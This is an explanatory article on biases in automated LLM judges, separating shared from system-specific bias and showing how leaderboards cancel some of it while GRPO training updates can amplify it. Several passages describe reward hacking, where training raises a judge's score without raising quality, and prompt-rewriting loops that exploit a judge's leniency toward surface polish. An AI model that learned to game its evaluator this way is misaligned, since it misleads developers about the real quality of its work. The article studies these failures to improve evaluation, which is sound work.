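# Judge biases that leave model rankings intact but steer training

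## One judge, two uses, and the parts of its bias

An automated judge is a model that scores or compares the responses of language models. Developers use one when there is no answer key, as with essays, chat replies or medical advice, and human readers would cost too much. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of a human preference label at a dollar or more, and that of a label from a strong language model at under a cent. But the cheaper labels are biased. A judge may give too high a score to answers that are long, sound confident or end with a neat summary. If such a bias raises every model's score by about the same amount, the judge still ranks the models correctly. But a model trained on the judge's scores can learn to write whatever the bias rewards, and checking that the ranking is correct won't reveal this problem.

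*JudgeStealer* (2026) describes two common ways to build a judge. A developer can prompt a general-purpose language model with grading instructions, or train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. A reward model learns from pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one, and training pushes the preferred response's number above the other's. It usually gives no reasons, whereas a prompted judge can. Both kinds can score one response, pick between two, or order a longer list.

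Lambert reprints a well-known grading prompt from MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat questions. The judge receives a user's question and two answers, and must write a short comparison before choosing the first answer, the second, or a tie. The prompt also includes an instruction to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, but the judge may not follow it.

### Ranking and reward

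Dietz's *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* distinguishes two uses of a judge in information retrieval (search engines, and chatbots that look up documents before they answer). As an evaluator, the judge scores each system's responses to produce a leaderboard. As a system component, it helps produce the responses by reordering search results, filtering training data or labeling new training examples. A judge that supplies the reward in training is also acting as a component.

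Dietz accepts the use of an LLM judge as a component of a retrieval system. When researchers used one to reorder the documents in entries to a 2024 retrieval competition, several of the systems improved according to human assessors. But Dietz worries that people validate a judge on older systems and keep trusting it after new systems have the same judge built in. Even when that doesn't happen, the distinction between evaluating systems and being a component of them matters, because the two uses depend on different parts of the judge's score.

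A policy is the model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. A reward is a number attached to a response. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to increase its average reward. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the judge scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This cycle repeats, often over thousands of batches or more.

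Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat that starts by switching a heater on and off at random. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and after many trials it learns a sensible rule from the reward alone. This is fine as long as the reward measures what the owner wants. When a judge is used to train a language model, the judge's score takes the place of the thermometer reading.

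By comparison, a leaderboard ranks models whose weights no longer change, so the judge's scores have no effect on what they write.

### The score and its error

The score S that a judge gives to a response has three parts:

S = q + b + noise

Here q is quality, the score the response would get under the standard the judge should apply. The bias b is the systematic part of the judge's error, and noise is the part that changes when the judge rescores the same response. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to study reward hacking, which is training that raises the judge's score without raising quality.

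The equation fits any judge, provided b may depend on both the prompt and the response, because b is defined as the average score the judge would give a response over many repeated readings, minus q. But b is hard to estimate because, as Wang and colleagues stress, nobody observes q directly. Researchers use a stand-in for q, such as human grades or the average of a panel of judges, and their estimate of b is only as good as that stand-in.

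Wang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by building a bias themselves. They take an ordinary judge's score and add a bonus, 0.5 in their main experiments, whenever a second model detects a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. The ordinary judge still has its own biases, but they know the exact size and trigger of the added one.

Noise is easier to measure because it only takes repeated scoring. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1000. Differences between repeat gradings made up 7.8% of the total variance. Averaging the repeats shrinks that share but doesn't change b. Lambert gives a matching rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI-generated preference data has the reverse.

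When a judge supplies rewards, its scores for different responses to the same prompt must differ by more than its noise. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on language model training, describes a screening test for this. The test shows whether the differences are stable, but *Thomson* states that passing it does not establish that they match the preferences of human experts. In the equation, repeated scoring can separate noise from q + b but cannot separate q from b.

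### Common-mode and differential bias

A leaderboard works with averages. Each system answers the same set of prompts, and its place depends on its mean score, so the bias enters only through its own mean over that system's responses. This mean bias splits into two parts:

mean bias of system i = c + dᵢ

The common-mode part c is the mean bias averaged over all systems in the comparison. The differential part dᵢ is system i's mean bias minus c, so the differential parts add up to zero.

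The terms come from electronics. A differential amplifier has two inputs and amplifies the voltage difference between them. Long audio cables carry the signal as a difference between two wires, and hum from nearby power lines reaches both wires about equally. The hum is the common-mode signal, and an ideal amplifier rejects it completely. Subtracting one system's mean score from another's removes c in the same way.

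Three situations are easy to confuse here.

- A constant in every score. The judge gives each response the same number of points too many or too few, whatever the response contains.
- A bias that depends on the response but averages out equally across systems. Suppose a judge adds one point to any response with a closing summary, and systems X, Y and Z each close 60% of their responses that way. Each gains 0.6 on average. If their mean qualities are 7.0, 6.5 and 6.0, their mean scores are 7.6, 7.1 and 6.6.
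- A bias that favours some systems. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) fitted a statistical model to MT-Bench verdicts and found that a GPT-4 judge systematically favoured models from its own provider's family.

On a leaderboard, the closing-summary case, the subject here, looks just like a constant bias, since X, Y and Z get the same mean scores as they would if the judge added 0.6 to every score. In both cases c is 0.6 and every dᵢ is zero.

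The difference appears only when one model answers one prompt several times. Suppose X answers the same question ten times, six times with a summary and four times without. A constant raises all ten scores equally, but the summary bonus gives six of the responses a one-point advantage over the other four that their quality doesn't explain. This is the within-prompt spread of the bias, and it affects training because an update compares responses to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, makes a similar distinction for picking the best of several responses, between the part of a score that all responses to the prompt share, which cancels out, and the part specific to one response, which affects the choice.

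Real judges' bias seems to combine a constant offset with a part that varies from essay to essay. In Sunkavalli's data, Llama 3.3 70B graded the Brazilian essays 30 points above the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded them 189 points below. Their correlations with the human grades were still close, at 0.50 and 0.53, because correlation ignores a constant offset. Differences in severity between the judges accounted for 16.7% of the variance in scores. Another 14.3% came from particular judges treating particular essays differently, which a constant offset cannot describe.

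Severity also varied with essay quality. Judges tended to mark weak essays up and strong ones down, though part of that pattern is a statistical artefact of using error-prone human grades as the reference. In a stricter check on four sets of English essays, Sunkavalli found the same pattern in two sets, the reverse in one, and neither in the other.

A statistical model that describes a judge's bias by a single number leaves out how that bias varies with who or what is being judged. Models of human examiners often have the same problem. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), they typically hold a rater's severity constant across the people graded, which may be unrealistic when raters treat some of those people differently.

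### A property of the judge and the systems together

Whether a bias is common-mode depends on the systems being compared as well as the judge. If we add a system W with a mean quality of 6.8 and no closing summaries, the same judge scores it 6.8. That puts W below Y, which scores 7.1 with a quality of only 6.5. The common-mode part falls from 0.6 to 0.45, and W has a differential part of −0.45. *Judging the Judges* (2026) raises a realistic version of this worry. A judge that favors heavily formatted text could disadvantage models whose training data contained less of it, while a comparison among models that all format heavily would show no problem.

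Published scores show the same dependence on the set. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five language models answered the 80 MT-Bench questions, and the same five models then judged all the answers on a scale from 1 to 10. The table uses the five judges' average score to stand in for quality and splits into parts the amount by which Gemini 3 Flash's scores exceeded that average.

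| System | Average of five judges | Gemini as judge | Excess | Differential part among all five | Differential part among the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.75 | 9.88 | +1.13 | +0.35 | +0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.72 | 9.71 | +0.99 | +0.22 | −0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.61 | 9.62 | +1.01 | +0.23 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.86 | 8.58 | +0.72 | −0.06 | |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.13 | 7.16 | +0.03 | −0.74 | |

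Among the top three systems, the Gemini judge's excess is almost entirely common-mode bias. It is about 1.04 points for each system, with differences of less than a tenth of a point, so the judge might appear generous by a constant amount if only those three were compared. Across all five systems, the common-mode part is 0.77 points and the differential parts range from −0.74 to +0.35. The judge happens to rank the systems correctly in both cases.

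These numbers call for some caution because the Gemini judge is one of the five on the panel, and the smallest differences in the table are within the margin of error. More importantly, Zhu and colleagues point out that the panel's average includes any bias that all the judges share. If all five overrate closing summaries, for example, the table cannot show it.

### Two meanings of leniency

The word "leniency" shows why constant bias needs to be distinguished carefully from response-dependent bias. In research on examiners, it usually means a general tendency to give higher marks than other graders do, the opposite of severity. In the simplest case, this bias is constant, and subtracting one number from every score removes it.

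Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, uses the word differently. Wahi ran automated loops in which one language model rewrote prompts to raise the scores that another gave. One task was rating code quality. The judge over-rewarded surface polish, such as conventional names, clean structure and helpful comments. One program reserved memory inside a busy loop and never released it, a fault that eventually crashes the process. The judge rated its robustness 4 out of 5, while the human expert rated it 1. Another program contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge also gave it 4 and approvingly described its error handling as defensive.

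These are individual cases, not a measured rate, but the kind of error is clear enough. A grader with constant generosity would give the leaking program three points too many however it looked. Wahi attributes the excess to the program's polish, so an untidy program with the same leak should get less of it. Unlike constant generosity, this leniency depends on the response. Wahi describes it as a consistent direction of error rather than noise, and argues that an optimiser can exploit that consistency.

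Both meanings can apply to the same judge. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open-weight models rate how relevant passages were to search queries, on a scale from 0 to 3. The ratings averaged 0.46 to 0.90 points above human ratings, depending on the model and the test collection. A constant bias could produce these averages, but the ratings consistently fell when passages were shortened without changing their meaning, so some of the inflation depended on length. The models also compared passages in pairs, where a constant bias would cancel out. In roughly 4 to 10% of pairs, the model still chose the less relevant passage regardless of which came first.

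## How a leaderboard cancels a shared bias, and when it fails to

Subtracting one system's mean score from another's removes the common-mode part of the judge's bias. If each system answers enough prompts for the noise to average out, what remains for systems i and j is

mean score of i − mean score of j = (qᵢ − qⱼ) + (dᵢ − dⱼ)

where qᵢ is the mean quality of system i and dᵢ is its differential bias.

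### The condition for a correct order

Suppose i is the better system. The judge ranks it above j as long as

dⱼ − dᵢ < qᵢ − qⱼ

Two systems stay in the right order if the bias favours the better one, or if it favours the worse one by less than the gap in quality between them. A whole ranking is correct if this holds for every pair of systems adjacent in quality.

The table shows the mean scores of systems X, Y and Z under two new sets of summary rates. The judge still adds one point for a closing summary.

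| System | Quality | Summary rate | Score | Changed summary rate | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7.0 | 48% | 7.48 | 35% | 7.35 |
| Y | 6.5 | 52% | 7.02 | 95% | 7.45 |
| Z | 6.0 | 50% | 6.50 | 50% | 6.50 |

With the first set of rates, Y gains 0.04 points on X from its summaries, too little to close the quality gap of 0.5. With the second set, Y writes summaries 60 percentage points more often than X, which gains it 0.60 points and puts it ahead. The common-mode part rises only from 0.50 to 0.60 and does not contribute to the reversal.

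The larger the quality gap between two systems, the more their behaviour can differ before the bias changes their order. With a one-point bonus for a summary, two systems half a point apart swap places only if the weaker one's summary rate is more than 50 percentage points higher. If they are a tenth of a point apart, a difference of more than 10 percentage points is enough.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a version of this for a set of systems. If any two true scores differ by at least ε, and the bias in each system's estimated score is smaller than ε/2, then the ranking is correct with high probability given enough data. The first set of rates fails this test as stated, because each bias is about 0.5 and ε/2 is 0.25. But they also note that a constant bias doesn't affect rankings, so we can subtract c first and apply the test to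 the differential parts. The first set then passes, with differential parts of at most 0.02, but the second set still fails because Y's differential part is +0.35.

### Win rates and Bradley–Terry strengths

Many leaderboards count wins instead of averaging scores. One common design reports each system's win rate against a fixed reference system, which is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the system's response to the reference's. If the judge adds the same constant to every score, the constant cancels within each comparison. A bonus for summaries may not cancel, because if the reference never writes them, every system that does will beat it more often. The systems' order should still hold as long as they all gain about equally.

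Two systems with the same average bias can still gain different amounts in win rate, though, because win rate doesn't depend on the margin of each win. Suppose the reference scores 7.0 on every prompt. System A has a quality of 6.6 on every prompt and gets the one-point summary bonus on half of them. System B has a quality of 6.55 and gets half a point on every prompt for its headings. Both have an average bias of 0.5, and their mean scores of 7.10 and 7.05 rank them correctly. But A beats the reference on only half the prompts, while B beats it narrowly on all of them.

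The Bradley–Terry model is a more careful way to turn wins into a ranking. It gives each system a strength θ and assumes that

log-odds that i beats j = θᵢ − θⱼ

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Equal strengths mean a 50% chance of winning, and an advantage of 1 means about 73%. A fitting program then finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. If the judge's bias adds c + dᵢ to the apparent strength of each system, the log-odds becomes

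(θᵢ + c + dᵢ) − (θⱼ + c + dⱼ) = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + (dᵢ − dⱼ)

So c drops out here too. No number of comparisons could reveal it, because adding the same amount to every strength leaves every predicted win rate unchanged.

The part of a bias that differs between systems does affect the result, but comparisons alone can't separate it from quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves that comparisons determine only apparent quality, which is quality plus whatever the judge adds for a biased feature such as length. If the judge favors length, a strong system that writes short answers can have the same record of wins as a weaker one that writes long answers. In 48 sets of real verdicts, every assumed size for the feature's effect fitted the data equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not change this.

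In practice, the choice between these methods seems to matter less than the choice of judge. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of judges as rankers of systems. Its 48 judges were 8 reward models and 10 language models, each of the latter used with four grading formats. Every judge scored the responses of 63 systems to 500 prompts. The reference ranking came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two anonymous responses and vote for the better one.

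The study compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It's 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Agreement with the human ranking didn't differ significantly between means, win rates and Bradley–Terry strengths, but the judge model and the grading format both had large effects. Asking the judge for a number or a verbal grade worked better on average than asking for a comparison with a fixed reference, which goes against common advice.

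Comparisons also introduce position bias, which separate scoring doesn't have. Judges often favour whichever response comes first, or whichever comes second. If every system appears equally often in each slot, this bias is common-mode and cancels, but an uneven schedule can make it differential. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* gives an example from the MT-Bench data, where an early Claude model appeared second far more often than first, and a Llama model the reverse. It estimated that judges favoured the second slot, which would have helped Claude, although the estimate's uncertainty interval included zero.

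### The same judge for every system

So far one judge has scored everything. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from research on human examiners, describes what happens when there are several. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, give its equation, which for a leaderboard reads

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θₙ − δₚ − αᵣ − τₖ

P(k) is the probability that judge r gives score k to system n's response to prompt p, and P(k − 1) is the probability of the next score down. A high value on the left means the judge leans towards the higher score. Four terms determine it:

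- θₙ is the ability of the system.
- δₚ is the difficulty of the prompt.
- αᵣ is the severity of the judge.
- τₖ is a threshold for score k, which allows some steps on the scale to be harder to reach than others.

If the same judge scores systems i and j on the same prompt, subtracting one equation from the other leaves θᵢ − θⱼ. The severity cancels along with the difficulty and the threshold. If judge r scores i and judge s scores j, the result is

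(θᵢ − θⱼ) − (αᵣ − αₛ)

and the system with the stricter judge loses ground. An analyst can still estimate the severities and correct for them if some systems have scores from both judges. Without any such overlap, a strict judge and a weak system look the same.

Sunkavalli's audit of essay graders shows how large the problem can be. The most lenient of the 12 judges, Llama 3.3 70B, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the Brazilian essays average grades that were 219 points apart. On four sets of English essays, the judges' average scores spanned between 15% and 33% of the scale, while the two trained human graders of each set differed by about 1%. A range over many judges is naturally wider than a gap between two people, but the judges' standard deviations were still about 8 to 15 times as large as the humans'.

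A judge can also change when its provider releases a new version. Sunkavalli measured five such steps on the Brazilian essays.

| Older judge | Newer judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

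All five changes were larger than chance would explain. Suppose the maintainers of a leaderboard add systems over several months, and score an older system with Sonnet 4.5 and a newer one with Sonnet 4.6. The newer system would have to be 133 points better to match the older one's score. The maintainers can fix this by rescoring the old responses with the new judge. They may be unable to go back to the old judge, since a provider can withdraw access to a model, as happened with Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

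Subtracting 133 points wouldn't fully repair the comparison either. In four of the five steps, both the judge's severity and its agreement with human grades changed, so the new version differed in more than how harshly it graded.

Even with a single judge, the Rasch equation removes only the severity that applies to every system. If a judge is stricter on some prompts than others, the difference cancels as long as all systems answer the same prompts. Strictness towards one system's responses doesn't cancel, and the equation would need an extra term to represent it. That term would depend on both r and n, which makes it a differential bias.

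Sachdeva and Boudol found both patterns in a different task. Nine language models rated social media comments for hate speech by answering ten questions about each. The models seemed to need much stronger evidence than human raters did to agree that a comment endorsed violence or genocide, but not to call it insulting. Their strictness also varied with the group a comment targeted.

### Close systems

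The smaller the quality gap between two systems, the less differential bias it takes to reverse their order, and people often use leaderboards to choose between nearly equal systems. In the five-judge MT-Bench data of Zhu and colleagues, for example, three different systems came first depending on which of the five models judged. One of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, tied for first under its own judgment, but the panel ranked it last. On a second benchmark, MindEval, four of the five judges gave identical rankings. Zhu and colleagues note that competitive models routinely differ by less than half a point.

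A judge can be right about most individual responses and still rank systems wrongly. Dorner and colleagues analyse the case where each response is either right or wrong and the judge's verdict agrees with the truth on a share r of them. If all the judge's errors favour a system, its score is too high by 1 − r, and if they all go against it, its score is too low by the same amount. So without further assumptions, we can trust the order of two systems only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 85% agreement, roughly the rate between judges and experts on MT-Bench, that is 30 percentage points. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and trusting their order would take agreement above 99%.

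This is a worst case, since a judge's errors won't usually all favour one system and go against its rival. But Dorner and colleagues also describe a fairly natural situation in which the ranking is completely reversed. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no questions, the judge's own answers serve as the answer key, and the judge is right on 80. System A gets those 80 right plus 5 more, and system B gets the same 80 plus 10 more. Each time a system is right where the judge is wrong, it disagrees with the key and loses a point. A therefore scores 95 and B scores 90, although B is better. In terms of the ranking condition, A has a bias of +10 and B has none, and this difference is larger than the quality gap of 5.

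The example assumes that the systems are right wherever the judge is right, which is only approximately true of real models. To see how much of the effect remains with real models, Dorner and colleagues used answers from Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, as the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. They then scored the ten models that led a public leaderboard in July 2024. The order of the ten was badly scrambled, though not fully reversed. The problem is worst for newly released models, which are more likely to be better than the judge.

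### Score ceilings

A limited scale can create a differential bias even when the judge tries to give every response the same bonus. Suppose the top score is 10 and the judge adds one point to every response. Half of System A's answers are worth 10 and half are worth 8, for a mean quality of 9.0. System B's answers are all worth 8.9. A's best answers stay at 10 while the rest rise to 9, so its mean score is 9.5. B's answers all get the full bonus, so its mean score is 9.9 and it ranks above A.

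Some judges do give scores this close to the ceiling, as the Gemini 3 Flash judge did for its top three systems on MT-Bench. Judges also tend to use only part of the scale. Gera and colleagues found that language models scoring from 0 to 100 kept returning to a few values, so many responses tied. For judges that gave a number or a verbal grade, so many systems had the same median that ranking by median usually failed to separate them. Reward models, which output continuous numbers, had no ties.

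In a milder form of the problem, Sunkavalli's judges tended to mark weak essays up and strong ones down. If this effect is smooth, it shrinks the gaps between scores without changing their order, but smaller gaps make it easier for any other bias to change the order. On the Brazilian essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human grades and the strongest fifth 216 points below, figures that Sunkavalli treats as upper limits.

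### Judges that favour their own answers

Self-preference is the clearest example of a differential bias, since it helps only one system in the comparison. It's also easy to confuse with quality, because a judge that ranks its own answers first may have written the best ones.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's preference for its own answers from the quality of those answers. Eight models answered 620 medical questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown in random order and without names. For each answer, the paper takes the average rank from the seven other models and subtracts the rank from the model that wrote it. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality cancels out.

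On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight models favored their own answers, from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The reported figures imply that the other judges placed GPT-5.6 Sol's answers at about 4.7 on average, while GPT-5.6 Sol placed them at about 1.7. Only 1.25 positions separated the systems that the whole panel ranked second to sixth, so a bias of this size could easily move a system past several rivals.

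Win rates alone would have been a misleading measure of self-preference. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, but the other judges also ranked its answers best, and its self-preference was only 0.97 positions. The two Qwen models ranked their own answers above those of fewer than a third of the competitors, but still placed them higher than any other judge did.

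Raw scores can also mislead, because they mix self-preference with severity. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher. Terra is probably strict with every answer, but less strict with its own. Its overall severity is common-mode and doesn't affect the order, so the higher ranking would come from the differential part, which is the smaller penalty it gives its own answers.

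Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers is the usual precaution, but it barely helps. When Ansari and colleagues repeated 200 of the questions with names showing, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. The judges are probably responding to familiar style or reasoning, which may also explain why the effect extends to families of models. Judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did, but this average includes each judge's own answer, so it doesn't show how much of the effect is preference for the other model in the family.

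A bias that all eight judges share would not show up here, just as it would not with the five-judge panel on MT-Bench. The doctors' review of the answers was also still incomplete.

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* estimated that the GPT-4 judge's family preference on MT-Bench gave models from the same provider an advantage of 0.411 log-odds on the Bradley–Terry scale. If two models are equally good, an advantage of that size raises the favoured model's chance of winning from 50% to about 60%. The analysis gives no uncertainty interval for this estimate. Correcting for family preference, position and length together produced a ranking with a Kendall's tau of 0.80 relative to the original, so about one pair of models in ten changed order.

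Self-preference isn't universal. Gera and colleagues found some cases of it, but the effect wasn't consistent when the same model used different grading formats.

### A shared bias that stops being shared

System W, the newcomer that wrote no summaries, has a counterpart in research on search engines. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) compared rankers, programs that sort documents by how relevant they are to a search query. Most of the rankers used language models, but some were "oracles" built from human relevance labels. The perfect oracle sorted the documents exactly by those labels, and the others did the same with deliberate mistakes added. The table shows some of the results on the 2019 test queries. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well a ranker fills its top ten places. The judge is Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the last column is the judge's score minus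 the human score.

| Ranker | Score from human labels | Score from judge | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword matching) | 0.506 | 0.712 | +0.206 |
| RankT5 (language model) | 0.731 | 0.916 | +0.185 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (language model) | 0.747 | 0.947 | +0.200 |
| Oracle with one swap | 0.824 | 0.827 | +0.003 |
| Perfect oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 | −0.028 |

The judge's bias raises the scores of the first three rankers by nearly the same amount, about 0.2 each with differences of no more than 0.021, and the judge orders them correctly. But it adds almost nothing to the oracles' scores. By the human labels, the perfect oracle is 0.145 better than Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the bias favours Flash by 0.228, so the judge ranks Flash above the oracle.

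Balog and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards rankers that use language models. But BM25 uses no language model and gets just as large an excess, so the judge may instead be underrating the oracles. The comparison also favours the oracles by design, because they are built from the same human labels used to score them. Any quirk or mistake in those labels helps the oracles and hurts the other rankers, which probably exaggerates the size of the reversal.

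When Balog and colleagues included only the oracle rankers, Kendall's tau between this judge and the human labels was 0.60 on the 2019 queries and 0.87 on the 2020 queries. With all the rankers included, it fell to 0.08 and 0.14. A high correlation on one set of systems is therefore weak evidence that a judge will agree with human labels on a set that includes a new kind of system.

### How well judges rank real systems

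In the JuStRank study, the best of the 48 judges, Qwen 2.5 72B using verbal grades, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83 with the human ranking. Several reward models with only 8 billion parameters did about as well as much larger language models, but this doesn't show whether they would also make good training signals. Judges that were better at picking the better of two individual responses were not always better at ranking systems.

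Gera and colleagues also measured something close to differential bias. For each system, they took its win rate against every other system according to the judge, subtracted the win rate according to human voters, and averaged the differences. One system's win is another's loss, so a bias that helps all systems equally can't appear in this measure. Some systems did well or badly with most judges. Athene-70B often ranked first, well above its rank from human voters, and GPT-4-0613 had a median rank of 38th, compared with 27th from the voters.

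They then calculated each judge's between-system spread, which is how much this bias varied from system to system. As the ranking condition predicts, judges with a larger spread tended to produce worse rankings, with a correlation of −0.56.

By comparison, the average squared error in a judge's win rates had almost no correlation with the quality of its ranking. Many judges exaggerated the differences between systems. For example, when human voters preferred the stronger system about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. These errors in the win rates are large, but they favour the better system, so they don't damage the ranking.

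Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, ran a stricter test with newer judges. They took 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems, each with a human vote. Five judges then compared the same pairs of responses in both orders. If a judge's verdict changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie. Before collecting the main results, Han and Kim registered a prediction that the median Kendall's tau with the human ranking would be above 0.8.

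It was 0.67, and the individual judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. The table's third column counts how many of the 36 possible pairs of systems the judge put in the wrong order, calculated from tau. The fourth counts how often the judge clearly preferred the same system as the human voters, among the 23 pairs where the human votes had a clear winner. The last shows how much higher, on average, the judge scored its own provider's systems than human voters did, with a win counting as 1 and a tie as 0.5.

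| Judge | Kendall's tau | Pairs out of order | Clear winners matched | Advantage to own provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 | 22 | +0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 | +0.07 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 | 7 | −0.07 |

GPT-6 Luna did much worse than the others, but it ran with its reasoning turned off, and it's unclear from the study whether the model or the setting was responsible. Leaving it out raises the median to 0.78, still below the registered threshold.

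With only nine systems, tau can't distinguish biased judges from careless ones, because each judge's result was within the range that random errors at the same rate would produce. Preferences for particular providers are better evidence of bias. Three of the five judges favoured their own provider, while Haiku disfavoured its own. Luna's largest preference was for Anthropic's systems, at +0.25. All five judges rated the Mistral and Alibaba systems lower than human voters did. Human voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine, while the Opus and Sonnet judges both ranked it fourth.

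Arena votes record what people liked, so a judge that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong. Han and Kim suggest, though the data can't test it, that the larger Claude models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do. If so, part of the measured bias comes from the voters' preferences.

Whichever standard is right, more comparisons from the same judge don't close the gap. Han and Kim drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts for each of the 23 pairs, to see how many a judge needed to reliably pick the same winner as the full set of human votes. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs. Opus never did so at any of these sample sizes on 8 pairs, Sonnet on 6 and Luna on 16. On those pairs, the judge's win rate was either on the wrong side of 50% or too close to it. When it is on the wrong side, a larger sample makes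 the judge more likely to pick the wrong winner.

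## What a training update keeps from the judge's score

A training update compares several responses from one policy to the same prompt, so a judge bias that cancels out in leaderboard rankings can still affect the update.

### One group-relative update

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used update of this kind, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second model, about as large as the policy, to predict what score to expect. GRPO saves this expense by using the average score of a group of responses instead. For each prompt, it follows these steps:

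1. The policy writes a group of responses. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, but 8 or 16 is common.
2. The judge scores each response.
3. The training program subtracts the group baseline, which is the group's mean score, from each score.
4. It divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which gives the response's advantage.
5. The optimiser changes the policy's weights to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Larger advantages have more effect.

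In the table, a policy answers one prompt four times, and the judge adds a point for a closing summary. The last column shows the advantages that an unbiased judge would give.

| Response | Quality | Summary | Score | Advantage | Advantage from quality alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | no | 8 | +1 | +1.41 |
| 2 | 7 | yes | 8 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | no | 7 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | yes | 7 | −1 | −1.41 |

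Responses 2 and 3 are equally good, but the update makes response 2 more likely and response 3 less likely. It also reinforces response 2 as strongly as response 1, even though response 1 is a point better.

If the judge is also two points too generous to everything, the scores become 10, 10, 9 and 9, the mean rises by two, and the advantages stay the same. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) works out a GRPO step exactly for right-or-wrong rewards and finds the same cancellation for any constant. So a constant bias is harmless in training, as it is on a leaderboard. A bias that depends only on the prompt is harmless too. If the judge is generous about maths questions, every response in a maths group gets the same extra points, and they cancel in the same way.

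The group baseline can remove part of an automatic checker's errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of fallible checkers that mark answers right or wrong. Suppose a checker randomly accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Wrong answers then earn 0.2 on average and right answers 0.9. The baseline removes the 0.2 that both receive, leaving a difference of 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. Learning is slower but goes in the right direction. This works only for random errors, not for errors that the policy can learn to trigger.

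### Eight equally good responses

Dividing by the standard deviation can greatly magnify a small bias. Suppose a policy gives eight equally good responses to a prompt, four of them with a closing summary, and the judge adds a bonus of δ for the summary. The bonus raises the mean score by δ/2, so every score lies δ/2 from the mean and the standard deviation is also δ/2. Dividing each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives the four responses with a summary an advantage of +1 and the other four an advantage of −1, whatever the size of δ.

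| Bonus for a summary | Advantages without the division | Advantages with the division | With the division and some noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1 | ±0.98 |
| 0.1 | ±0.05 | ±1 | ±0.45 |
| 0.01 | ±0.005 | ±1 | ±0.05 |

The last column shows approximate average advantages when the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Noise increases the standard deviation of the scores without favouring either kind of response, so a very small bias has little effect. Real differences in quality reduce the bias's effect in the same way. Dividing by the standard deviation is therefore most harmful when the judge is consistent and the responses are about equally good.

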